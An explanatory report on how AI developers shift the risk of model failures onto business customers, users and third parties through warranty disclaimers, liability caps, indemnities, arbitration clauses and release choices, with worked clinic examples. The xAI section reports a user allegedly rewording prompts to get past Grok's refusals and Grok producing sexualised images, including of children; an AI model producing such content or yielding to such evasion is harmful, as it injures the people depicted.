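# Who Bears the Risk When AI Developers Reduce Their Own Exposure

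## What does it mean to reduce exposure by moving risk to someone else?

Risk transfer is a change in who bears an expected loss, whether or not the size of the loss changes. Companies often transfer risk, as when a warehouse owner buys fire insurance or a builder's contract makes a subcontractor liable for faulty wiring. FedVTE, a US government training service for cybersecurity staff, lists contracts with third parties, hold-harmless agreements, insurance and warranties as examples.

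Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models sell access under terms that limit what customers can claim. They also decide whether to release a model to a few selected groups first, to anyone with an account, or as a file that anyone can download. Any of these choices can lower what a failure would cost the company. Some also make failure less likely, but some leave the danger unchanged.

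### The four parties

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it. A business customer is an organisation that pays to use the model in its own work or build it into a product. An end user is a person who uses the model, directly or through a business customer's product. A third party is someone who can be harmed by the model's use but has no contract covering that use.

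The same injury can fall on an end user or on a third party. A man who types his symptoms into a chatbot is an end user and has accepted its terms. OpenAI's terms put any use of the output at the user's "sole risk", according to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, a paper on medical use of chatbots. If his doctor consults the chatbot instead, the man is a third party and has accepted no terms. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, defines end users more broadly, as all the people or businesses that a system ultimately affects, which would include the doctor's patient. The narrower definition is more useful for tracing risk because it separates people who agreed to terms from people who didn't.

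Real chains have more than four links. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. In its hypothetical hospital example, one firm supplies software that turns doctors' speech into text, and a second supplies a tool that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The speech firm ships an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. This shifts the sepsis estimates, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis tool. Its maker loses the contracts and may not know that the speech firm exists.

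In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues introduced the term "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as firms' limited view of the supply chain beyond their own contract partners. When nobody can trace a loss back along the chain, it tends to stay with whoever first suffers it.

### Exposure, and a case with numbers

A party's exposure is its expected loss, meaning the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. The loss is the harm the party suffers plus the payments it must make, minus what it recovers from others. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, advises hospitals to begin with the same two quantities by asking how likely a tool's output is to be wrong and how wrong it might be.

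In a hypothetical case, a software firm pays a developer 60,000 dollars a year for access to a model and builds an assistant for clinics. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant causes a 2 million dollar injury to a patient, so the expected loss is 2,000 dollars a year. The software firm is the business customer, the clinic staff are the end users, and the patient is a third party.

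Who bears the 2,000 dollars depends on the law and the contracts. The developer might have to pay for the whole injury. Or the software firm might have to pay the patient and, under its contract with the developer, recover no more than one year's fees. If the injury happened, the firm would pay 2 million dollars, recover 60,000 and lose 1.94 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of that each year, its expected loss is 1,940 dollars a year. Or the patient might recover nothing from anyone.

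| Expected loss per year, in dollars | Developer | Software firm | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in full | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Software firm pays and can recover only 60,000 from the developer | 60 | 1,940 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Patient recovers nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The total is the same in every row because whatever one party pays, another receives. The payments cancel when one adds up the columns, leaving only the chance of injury multiplied by its size. A developer that moves from the first row to the second cuts its own exposure by 97 percent without making any patient safer. In *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), its guide for organisations that run information systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states more generally that risk transfer "reduces neither the likelihood of harmful events occurring nor the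 consequences".

Ordinary accident law can produce the bottom row without any contract. Shavell (2005) sets out the two basic rules in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident always pays for it, which gives the top row if the law treats the developer as the cause. Under negligence, the dominant rule, the injurer pays only if its care fell below the courts' standard, so the patient bears the loss if the developer, the software firm and the clinic all took due care.

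The table has no column for the clinic, although Medical Economics (2026), a trade publication for doctors, notes that in most US states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches patient care. Its figures hold only if a firm that pays 60,000 dollars a year for its main ingredient could pay a patient 2 million. The table also excludes the cost of obtaining compensation. Shavell cites estimates from 1985 to 2000 that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, the first two rows would each increase by at least 2,000 dollars a year, and the row in which the patient recovers nothing would look cheapest.

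An expected loss of 2,000 dollars a year is also a heavier burden in the patients' column than in the developer's, even though the figures are equal. In 999 years out of 1,000 nobody in this case loses anything, and in the other year one person suffers a 2 million dollar injury. A developer with thousands of customers can treat such losses as a small running cost, but a patient can't spread hers unless she has insurance. Economists call people risk-averse if they would pay to avoid such a gamble, and in Shavell's analysis the ideal arrangement leaves risk-averse people bearing none of the risk.

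The total stays the same only because the case fixes the chance of injury at 1 in 1,000. Shavell writes the full social cost of an accident risk as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on precautions, *h* is the harm and *p*(*x*) is its probability, which falls as precautions rise. The table shows *p*(*x*)*h* for a single level of precaution. Once the parties know which row applies to them, they may change what they spend on precautions, so the total could go up or down. A developer with 60 dollars at stake has less reason to pay for testing than one with 2,000, while a software firm with 1,940 at stake may start paying a nurse to check the assistant's answers.

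### Reducing a risk, paying someone to carry it, and leaving it

A developer can reduce its exposure by making the harm rarer or milder. Suppose it tests the model on clinical records, repairs what it finds and halves the chance of injury to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss falls to 1,000 dollars, and every row of the table shrinks too. NIST calls this mitigation. The extreme version is avoidance, in which the developer refuses to sell to clinics at all. This removes the risk, but also whatever good the assistant would have done. Hopkins and colleagues make a related distinction between two responses to harm: prevention, which comes before an injury, and reparation, which compensates for one afterwards and so moves a loss that has already happened.

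The developer can instead pay someone to carry the risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge 2,000 dollars a year, plus its own costs, to break even. A customer can also take on the risk in exchange for a lower price. Suppose the developer would have charged 62,000 dollars for a contract under which it covered every injury in full, and charges 60,000 for the contract with the limit. The software firm then gets a 2,000 dollar discount for taking on 1,940 dollars of expected loss, which is a fair trade. If the price would have been 60,000 either way, the firm carries the risk without compensation. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, because they see only the signed contract.

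Accounts conflict on how much bargaining power buyers have. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), buyers who could face regulatory liability commonly negotiate for information and for promises about performance. It forecasts that providers of agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own, will resist such promises because unwanted actions are hard to predict. Hopkins and colleagues describe model providers whose non-negotiable terms leave downstream firms to absorb the risk, and Brown expects small firms to have little power to change a large supplier's contract. Mello, by contrast, told hospitals in 2024 that they were in a great position to bargain because many vendors wanted their business.

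These views conflict less than they seem to, because Mello was talking about finished medical tools, which many companies sell, and the others mostly about the large suppliers further up the chain. The software firm in the clinic case buys from those suppliers and sells to clinics. Clinics can press it to accept liability, and it may have little chance of passing that liability up to the developer. None of these sources measured prices, so they don't show how often customers are paid for the risk they take.

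The remaining possibility is to leave the risk with people who get nothing for it. NIST's definitions of transfer and sharing don't really cover this, because they describe an organisation shifting responsibility to other organisations, typically an insurer or a better-qualified partner. A patient is neither. She set no price for taking on the risk and may not know that the assistant exists. Brown comes closer in writing that AI systems can impose "external costs" that reach well beyond their direct users. Patients arguably do get something in return, in quicker or cheaper care, but whether that counts as compensation is a question of fairness that can't be settled by arithmetic.

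### The contract terms

Developers move most of the risk through four kinds of contract term. The simplest is the warranty disclaimer. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) explains that a warranty is a vendor's legally binding assurance about a system's behavior, quality and compliance with the law. In a disclaimer, the developer declines to promise that the product is accurate, safe or fit for a purpose. If the assistant then gives a wrong dose, the software firm has not broken a promise it could be sued over.

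A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. The 60,000 dollars in the middle row is a cap equal to one year's fees. Caps can be far lower for people who pay little. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms as capping liability at the amount paid or 100 dollars, whichever is greater.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs if an outsider brings a specified kind of claim against it. If the developer indemnifies the software firm against patients' claims, and no cap applies, the case moves from the middle row back to the top one. If the firm instead indemnifies the developer, the firm ultimately pays when a patient sues the developer and wins. An indemnity covers only the kind of claim it specifies, so one against copyright claims does not cover an injury. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns health-care buyers in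 *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that AI vendors often try to exclude claims arising from the model's outputs, which are the most likely source of trouble for a clinic.

In an arbitration clause, the parties agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and they often give up the right to sue as a group. The clause changes exposure indirectly, by affecting how much it costs to bring a claim and how likely the claim is to succeed, rather than by naming a sum of money.

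All four apply only between the parties who agreed to them. A patient who signed nothing generally has whatever rights the law gives her, and a cap in the contract between the developer and the software firm limits only what those two can recover from each other.

### The release choices

In a staged release, the developer gives access to selected groups first and widens it over time. With open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Brown places these choices on a scale from models that never leave the company to models released in full with their training data and software. The developer has more control towards the closed end, where it can restrict what a hosted model produces, limit how heavily customers use it and watch for misuse, although researchers have got around such controls. Towards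 the open end, outsiders can inspect and repair the model themselves, but the developer can do little to limit what they do with it.

Release choices are harder to classify than contract terms because a single measure can both reduce the total harm and move what remains. Suppose the clinic assistant is meant for twenty clinics that share its risk equally, so each accounts for 100 dollars of the 2,000-dollar expected yearly loss. The developer and the software firm agree to begin with two clinics for a year, which carries an expected loss of 200 dollars. The trial reveals a fault, and the developer repairs it, halving the chance of injury before the other eighteen clinics join. The expected loss over two years is 1,200 dollars, compared with 4,000 for an immediate full release. However, eighteen clinics go without an assistant for a year when it might have helped their patients.

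Suppose the developer charges nothing for the trial year and keeps its cap at the fees paid, so the cap is zero. The developer would have borne 3 percent of any loss under the ordinary contract, but during the trial the software firm bears all of it. The trial also shifts the risk of physical injury onto patients at the two trial clinics, who encounter the assistant before anyone has found the fault, whereas the other eighteen clinics receive it after the repair.

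## What risk do individual users accept in the terms of service?

A person who opens a chatbot account has to accept the developer's standard terms or not use the service, while a clinic or a software firm may be able to negotiate its contract. The large developers' standard terms all contain a warranty disclaimer and a liability cap, but they differ on indemnities and on how a user can bring a claim.

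### Three sets of terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI provides the services "as is" and doesn't promise that they will be accurate. Users accept the "sole risk" of using outputs and agree to evaluate them before using or sharing them. They also agree not to use output about a person for any purpose that could materially affect that person, including medical decisions. Read literally, this means that someone who types in their own symptoms and acts on the answer has broken the contract as well as taken the risk.

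OpenAI caps its liability at 100 dollars or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. It also excludes indirect losses, such as profits a user misses because of a wrong answer. If a subscriber who has paid 20 dollars a month for a year loses 10,000 dollars through an error, she can recover at most 240 dollars under the contract, even if the whole loss counts as direct. She bears the remaining 9,760 dollars. A free user with the same loss could recover at most 100 dollars.

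To recover even that much, the user must first try to settle informally for up to 60 days. After that the dispute goes to private arbitration, unless it qualifies for small claims court or she opted out within 30 days of opening her account. She also gives up jury trials and class actions. The class-action waiver probably matters most, because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over 240 dollars, while 100,000 people with the same complaint would together have 24 million dollars at stake. OpenAI makes some allowance for this by grouping claims. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch, though 100,000 claims would still need 2,000 batches.

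OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, not from individuals.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, move more risk to the individual. The cap counts only the last six months' fees, so the same subscriber could recover at most 120 dollars. The terms also exclude both direct and indirect damages, so the cap matters only if that exclusion fails. Users must also indemnify Anthropic, without limit, against claims related to their use, or even "alleged use", of its services. If a third party won 500,000 dollars from Anthropic over something the subscriber did with its model Claude, Anthropic could claim the full amount from her, but she could recover no more than 120 dollars if Claude caused her a loss of the same size. However, the terms contain no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, and disputes go to ordinary courts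 in San Francisco.

SpaceXSI, long known as xAI, develops the chatbot Grok. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October 2026, cap its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or everything the user has paid, and lift the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That is slightly more generous than the other two, but SpaceXSI also disclaims liability for personal injury and emotional harm, and individuals owe it a broad indemnity. Parents who let a teenager use Grok must accept the terms themselves and take responsibility for all of the teenager's use, so a parent could owe the indemnity for something the teenager typed. Users must bring federal claims within one year and state claims within two years and a day, in one of two Texas counties. People who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead.

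| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| Cap (100 dollars if greater) | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees | All fees paid |
| Cap after two years at 20 dollars a month | 240 dollars | 120 dollars | 480 dollars |
| Individuals owe an indemnity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | San Francisco courts | Texas courts |
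| Class actions | Waived | Not waived | Waived |

Users who sue a developer outside the court named in its terms of service can be sued in return. After Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, the company sued her in 2026, arguing that its terms required her to sue in Texas. In August, xAI asked a Texas federal court to let its suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

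### European terms

OpenAI gives users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK a separate contract. Anthropic also offers a version of its terms through an Irish subsidiary. Under this version, an individual who builds on Claude through Anthropic's API counts as a consumer, while under the American terms the commercial contract covers her.

SpaceXSI's terms are the easiest to compare because the company prints its European changes underneath its general terms. The indemnity does not apply to consumers in Europe. The company accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaking the contract and for losses reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. It acknowledges that European law gives consumers a guarantee covering the service. Irish law and courts replace Texan ones, and users keep any protections their home country doesn't allow a contract to remove.

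The terms require a parent in Dallas, but not one in Dublin, to indemnify SpaceXSI for a teenager's use of Grok. The difference is most likely due to European consumer law.

### What one study found in six services

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider group of developers, using the terms a consumer in the European Union would meet. It covers ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the French service Le Chat and the Chinese service DeepSeek. The researchers archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025 and wrote a codebook, a fixed list of 59 questions with typical answers and examples, on matters such as quality, liability and applicable law. Four annotators worked in pairs, with a different pair for each service. Both members of a pair answered the questions separately, recording only what the text stated, and an annotator with experience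 of legal terms then settled their disagreements.

The pairs of annotators disagreed 86 times about what the terms contained. Copilot and DeepSeek accounted for 47 of these disagreements, while Le Chat, whose terms fit on one web page, accounted for 2. In most cases, one annotator had reported something that the other hadn't. If people working from a checklist disagree this often, an ordinary user who skims the terms is unlikely to do better.

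All six services disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. None described specifically what the user would get, and all reserved the right to change the service without notice. These terms applied to paying users too.

The study found that all six developers refused liability for what users typed and what the model produced, and made users solely responsible for both, including when an outsider complained. Google's terms were a little milder because they had no explicit "as is" clause and no explicit ban on reverse engineering or jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), but they gave no more assurance about accuracy than the others did. DeepSeek applied only Chinese law, wherever the user lived. Mistral, which runs Le Chat, barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them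 to, and didn't distinguish between individuals and businesses.

Pandit and colleagues accept that holding users responsible for their inputs could be fair, but object that hidden filters decide which inputs break the rules. They consider responsibility for outputs much harder to defend. An output depends on the model, the user's words and the developer's hidden instructions, so nobody can be certain that a bad one came from the user alone. The user's only remedy is to reword the request, which may not work. This argument seems right for accidents but less convincing for someone who keeps rewording a request until the model produces something illegal.

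The study covers only consumer accounts, so its results don't carry over to business contracts, and it leaves out xAI and Meta. Because it examines only the text of the terms, "no liability for outputs" means that the terms accept none, though a court might still impose some. The study doesn't count how often developers suspended users, invoked these clauses or paid claims. It argues that the terms are potentially unfair under European law, but no court has yet ruled on that argument in its six cases. The study does establish how much risk developers ask consumers to take, which is an upper limit on how much risk the contracts shift.

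### From words to actions

As developers have added agents to their products, they have made users responsible for what the model does as well as what it writes. A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, so the user has a chance to catch the mistake, but an agent may send an email or buy a ticket before the user has checked it.

The section on "dots and related agentic features" in OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) makes the user responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares on her behalf. She decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and she must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. She is also responsible for its purchases and must take up any errors with her bank or payment provider.

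Suppose she asks an agent to book a flight for about 300 dollars and it buys a non-refundable ticket for 3,000. Under these terms, she is responsible for the purchase. Her bank might not reverse the charge, since she gave the agent her card and permission to use it. If she could show that OpenAI was at fault, the cap would limit her recovery to 240 dollars, or 8 percent of the price.

Anthropic had already made users responsible for "all Actions" in October 2025. Users acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on Actions without independently confirming their accuracy. This advice works better for drafts than for actions, because a user can correct a letter before she posts it but can't recall an email that an agent has sent. If she approves every step, she loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

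SpaceXSI lists web browsing, running code, changing files and dealing with financial institutions among the actions that Grok may take, and leaves the user with "any consequences, costs, or liabilities". The wording is slightly inconsistent, since the user is responsible for agentic actions in general in one sentence but accepts liability for those she directs in another. If Grok deleted a folder she had never mentioned, the broader sentence would make her bear the loss, but the narrower one arguably wouldn't.

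People who act for others, such as stockbrokers, often owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty. A developer could try to rule out any such duty by stating that neither it nor its model is the user's legal agent. Loyal Agents, a project that classifies AI providers' terms, found no such express clause in Anthropic's consumer contract. It describes the contract as allocating risk implicitly, through its disclaimer, liability cap and language on reliance. That leaves users some room to argue that they are owed more than the disclaimer suggests.

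### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI tried to enforce an indemnity against an individual user. It sued a South Carolina man in a Texas federal court, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (Brittain, 2026) called the suit one of the first that an AI company had brought against its own user for generating explicit material. The nearest precedent in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) is Microsoft's 2024 suit against a cybercrime ring.

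The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes the company's complaint, which says the man opened several accounts under false identities and uploaded ordinary photographs. It says that when Grok refused his requests, he "repeatedly submitted further prompts" with alterations to get past its safeguards. xAI asked for damages and a permanent ban. It also relied on the indemnity in its terms, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reproduces, to make him cover its costs if his victims sued the company. Techdirt found no sign that any of them had sued.

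Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a January 2026 case brought by a woman who had posted a clothed photograph of herself and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a bikini picture and published it on X. In March the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced a class action for minors, alleging that xAI had deliberately designed Grok to produce explicit content for financial gain. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in London over sexualised images of herself.

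In its 29 October defence to Asato's claim, SpaceXSI argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports. It also argued that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy. Asato replied that the company had admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls, while claiming to be "a neutral bystander". Pandit and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 13 providers' terms by Edwards and colleagues, who thought the whole industry was moving towards presenting itself as a neutral intermediary.

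The company's positions in Texas and London are consistent, since in both it blames the person who wrote the prompt. If its allegations are true, the man in Texas knew what he wanted and knew from Grok's refusals that it was forbidden, which makes him a very suitable person to bear the loss.

That reasoning is harder to apply to Grok's output as a whole. xAI's own complaint lists 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the US center for missing and exploited children for the year, so the company could see much of what its users were doing. The Next Web also cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images around the turn of the year, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. According to Tech Brew, the period was eleven days, or more than 270,000 images a day. A few determined users getting around a sound filter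 could hardly have produced that many.

Winning in Texas might not bring xAI much money either, because one man is unlikely to be able to pay the damages from a large class action. His promise to indemnify xAI also doesn't reduce what his victims can claim from the company. The suit may still deter other users. In a separate case over where plaintiffs must sue, xAI has argued that three X users accepted its updated terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts, according to KQED. If courts accept such a click as consent, people who object to what Grok did may be bound by xAI's terms as end users.

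### How well the developers' reasons hold up

Developers can reasonably argue that they can't see how people use their models. The same answer about a drug dose might go to a novelist, a nursing student or the parent of a sick child, and only the user knows which. A developer that had to pay for every bad outcome would have to assume the worst each time, and would probably refuse many harmless questions. On this view, the person who decides to rely on an answer should bear the risk.

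Users know why they are asking a question, but many ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge whether the response is right. They can't inspect the training data or the hidden instructions, and the developer may change the model without telling them. A parent can decide whether to trust a chatbot with a medicine dose, but can't tell if it has become worse at doses since last month. Developers also know more about how people will use some products than others. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and in the same document sets terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, where it can expect questions about patients.

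Another argument is that warnings make people check. Anthropic prints its disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that you see it". This only works on people who open the document, and the research Pandit and colleagues review has repeatedly found that most don't. A warning next to the answer would be more likely to work. Even then, checking may not be worth the user's time. If one answer in 1,000 leads to a 1,000-dollar loss, the expected loss is one dollar per answer, while five minutes of checking costs 1.67 dollars for someone who values her time at 20 dollars an hour. She would be sensible to skip the check, and under the terms she would bear any loss. But if she were using an agent with access to her credit card, a few minutes of supervision could easily save her more than it cost.

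The third argument concerns cost. Anthropic says it would not offer the services on these terms without its limits on liability. This is persuasive for free accounts, because a company can't cover $10,000 losses for people who pay it nothing, even if it gets some value from training on their conversations. It is weaker for subscribers, who pay but get the same disclaimer and a cap of a few hundred dollars. None of the three standard contracts lets them pay more for greater protection.

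The contracts are some evidence of which limits a developer needs, because each company does without a term that another requires. OpenAI doesn't ask individual users for an indemnity. Anthropic doesn't require arbitration or a class-action waiver. In Europe, SpaceXSI offers Grok without the indemnity and accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses. These differences don't show that any of the companies could drop every limit at once and keep its prices. Outside Europe, all three keep the warranty disclaimer and the cap.

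## What do business customers gain and give up through indemnities?

Under a developer's commercial contract, a business usually gets a protection that individual subscribers don't. If someone sues the business for copyright infringement over the model's output, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages, provided the business has met certain conditions. In return, the business promises to cover some claims that outsiders bring against the developer.

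The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, treats contract as the starting point for deciding who is liable when AI causes harm. In a contract between a developer and a business customer, the indemnities often have the most money at stake, because the liability cap usually doesn't apply to them.

### Anthropic's two promises

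Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require Anthropic and the customer to indemnify each other. Anthropic must defend the customer if a third party claims that the customer's paid, authorised use of the service, or the output from that use, violates intellectual property rights. Anthropic must also pay any court judgment and any settlement it has approved. Its indemnity also covers claims about the data it used to train the model.

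The customer, in turn, indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to whatever the customer or its users submit to the model. The indemnity also covers claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, the terms for a specific service, or the ban on using Claude to build a competing product. "Users" includes the customer's own customers, so a software firm that sells to a clinic is responsible for claims related to what a nurse there types.

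Neither side has to pay to the extent that a claim arises from the other's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from:

- changes the customer made to the service or its outputs
- combining either of them with technology or content from elsewhere
- the customer's inputs or other data
- use that the customer knew, or should have known, would infringe someone's rights
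- putting into practice a patented invention that appears in an output
- use of an output in trade that allegedly violates a trademark.

The exclusion for combinations could be a problem for a firm whose whole product is Claude combined with its own software. The words "to the extent" help the firm, because if the model reproduces a textbook page from its training data, the firm's software didn't cause the copying. The firm is in a weaker position if its software searches the web and passes pages to the model.

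Outside the indemnities, each party's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither can recover indirect losses such as lost profits. These limits don't apply to the indemnities, so a firm that pays $60,000 a year could have Anthropic pay a $2 million copyright judgment in full, but it could also owe Anthropic $2 million over something the firm submitted.

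To be indemnified, a customer must let Anthropic choose the lawyers, set the strategy and decide whether to settle. The customer can reject a settlement only if it would require the customer to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. If the customer reports the claim late and the delay seriously harms the defence, Anthropic no longer has to pay.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. An older contract, *Business terms*, still circulates, and OpenAI keeps a version dated November 2023 in its archive. Under the older contract, the customer covers claims related to its inputs, to applications it builds on the model, and to use that breaks the agreement. By May 2025, OpenAI had replaced "Input" with "Customer Content", which a later version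 defines as both input and output. This change made customers responsible for claims about what the model writes, even if they only use ChatGPT internally and build nothing on it.

*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (ConductAtlas, 2026) records that the current agreement still places indemnities outside the cap. Unlike Anthropic's terms, the agreement also lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The May 2025 version contains a modest warranty that the service will match its documentation, while Anthropic makes no promise about how its service performs.

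OpenAI promises in its service terms of November 2026 to cover claims about outputs, with six exceptions. It withdraws the cover if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. The software firm could therefore lose its protection because one nurse ignored a source notice. OpenAI also withdraws the cover if the output was "used in combination with" products from elsewhere, and it doesn't limit this exception with the words "to the extent". Read literally, the exception would exclude almost everyone who builds an application on the model, even though the clause is addressed to those customers. A court would probably read it more narrowly, but the firm would have to argue the point during a lawsuit.

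OpenAI's indemnity does not cover some products, including Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. It also excludes beta services, including previews and early access, so a customer that tries a new model early gives up its indemnity for that model. ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) quotes the main agreement as ruling out any liability for beta services.

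Microsoft puts five conditions on its Customer Copyright Commitment. The customer must not interfere with the safety systems, must have the right to use its inputs, and must not use output that it should know is likely to infringe. The claim can't be about a trademark. Customers who can configure the safety systems must also follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, which require them to give the model a standing instruction to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied material, and keep the test report to show Microsoft if there is a claim. The customer has to prove that it did all this.

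Customers who use Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, for open-ended text must also run a filter that detects protected text. Some run it asynchronously, so users see an answer before the check finishes. If the filter later flags the text, Microsoft's indemnity commitment doesn't cover it, which leaves the customer without protection for the passages most likely to get it sued. According to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, also lose cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

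For customers who build on its models directly, Google's April 2026 list of indemnified services includes only generally available versions of its own models, such as Gemini and the video model Veo (Google Cloud, 2026). The clause quoted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* requires the customer to have paid for the service and excludes use on credits or a free tier, so a start-up running on free Google credits would have no cover. A paying customer loses cover for any output it keeps using after the rights holder complains.

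### Two claims against the clinic assistant

Suppose the software firm that pays 60,000 dollars a year for a model faces two lawsuits over its clinic assistant. A publisher claims that the assistant reproduced long passages from its drug handbook, and a patient claims that the assistant gave a wrong dose. Each would win 2 million dollars.

Under Anthropic's terms, the firm reports the publisher's claim and Anthropic takes over the defence. Who pays then depends on where the passages came from. If the model learned them in training and no exclusion applies, Anthropic pays the 2 million dollars and the firm pays nothing. If the firm had loaded the handbook into the assistant to look up doses, the passages were an input, so the firm pays the publisher itself and must also cover any claim the publisher brings against Anthropic.

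The publisher could also sue a clinic that had copied the passages into its own leaflets. Anthropic's indemnity protects the software firm and its staff, but not the clinics that buy from the firm. A clinic would need its own indemnity from the software firm.

Anthropic has no duty to defend the firm against the patient's claim, so the firm hires its own lawyers and, if it loses, pays her $2 million. Injury law mainly determines what she can claim and from whom. The firm can then try to recover money from Anthropic, but it bought the model "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and accepted responsibility for deciding when a person should review the outputs. Even if the firm won, it would get at most $60,000. An arbitrator might also treat the firm's payment to the patient as an indirect loss, which the terms exclude completely.

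The firm's expected loss was 1,940 dollars a year when it could recover a full year's fees. Under these terms it would more likely recover nothing, which raises its expected loss to the full 2,000 dollars.

The patient might prefer to sue Anthropic, which has more money than the firm. Anthropic would then bear the loss itself unless her claim related to the firm's inputs or to forbidden use. Because "related to" is loose, Anthropic could argue that a wrong answer is always related to the question that produced it. The firm would reply that this reading makes its promise to Anthropic cover nearly everything the model does, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause.

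OpenAI wouldn't need that argument under its May 2025 wording, which makes the customer cover any claim related to an application it builds. The firm would have to pay both the patient's damages and OpenAI's lawyers, with no cap.

Microsoft goes further for what it calls "High-Risk Use", meaning any use in which an error could cause death or serious injury, which would include an assistant that gives doses. The customer must cover every claim arising from such use, even if the patient alleges that Microsoft designed the service negligently, and no limit elsewhere in the contract applies. American courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract explicitly requires it, as Microsoft's does. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a clarification in November of its rules on responsible AI use, but no change to this clause that month.

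| Who pays the 2 million dollars? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher sues the firm over text from the model's training | Anthropic, unless an exclusion applies | OpenAI, unless an exclusion applies | Microsoft, if the firm can prove it used the safeguards |
| Publisher sues the firm over text the firm loaded without permission | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Patient sues the firm | Firm, which recovers 60,000 dollars at most | Firm, which recovers 60,000 dollars at most unless OpenAI was grossly negligent | Firm |
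| Patient sues the developer | Anthropic, unless the claim relates to inputs or forbidden use | Firm | Firm |

The last row assumes that the firm has 2 million dollars. If it has less, the developer can recover only what the firm can pay under the indemnity.

### A firm caught between two contracts

Suppose each of the software firm's twenty clinics insists on an indemnity of up to $1 million against patients' claims, and a patient wins $2 million from one clinic. The firm owes that clinic $1 million and can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. It loses at least $940,000, nearly sixteen times what it pays for the model in a year.

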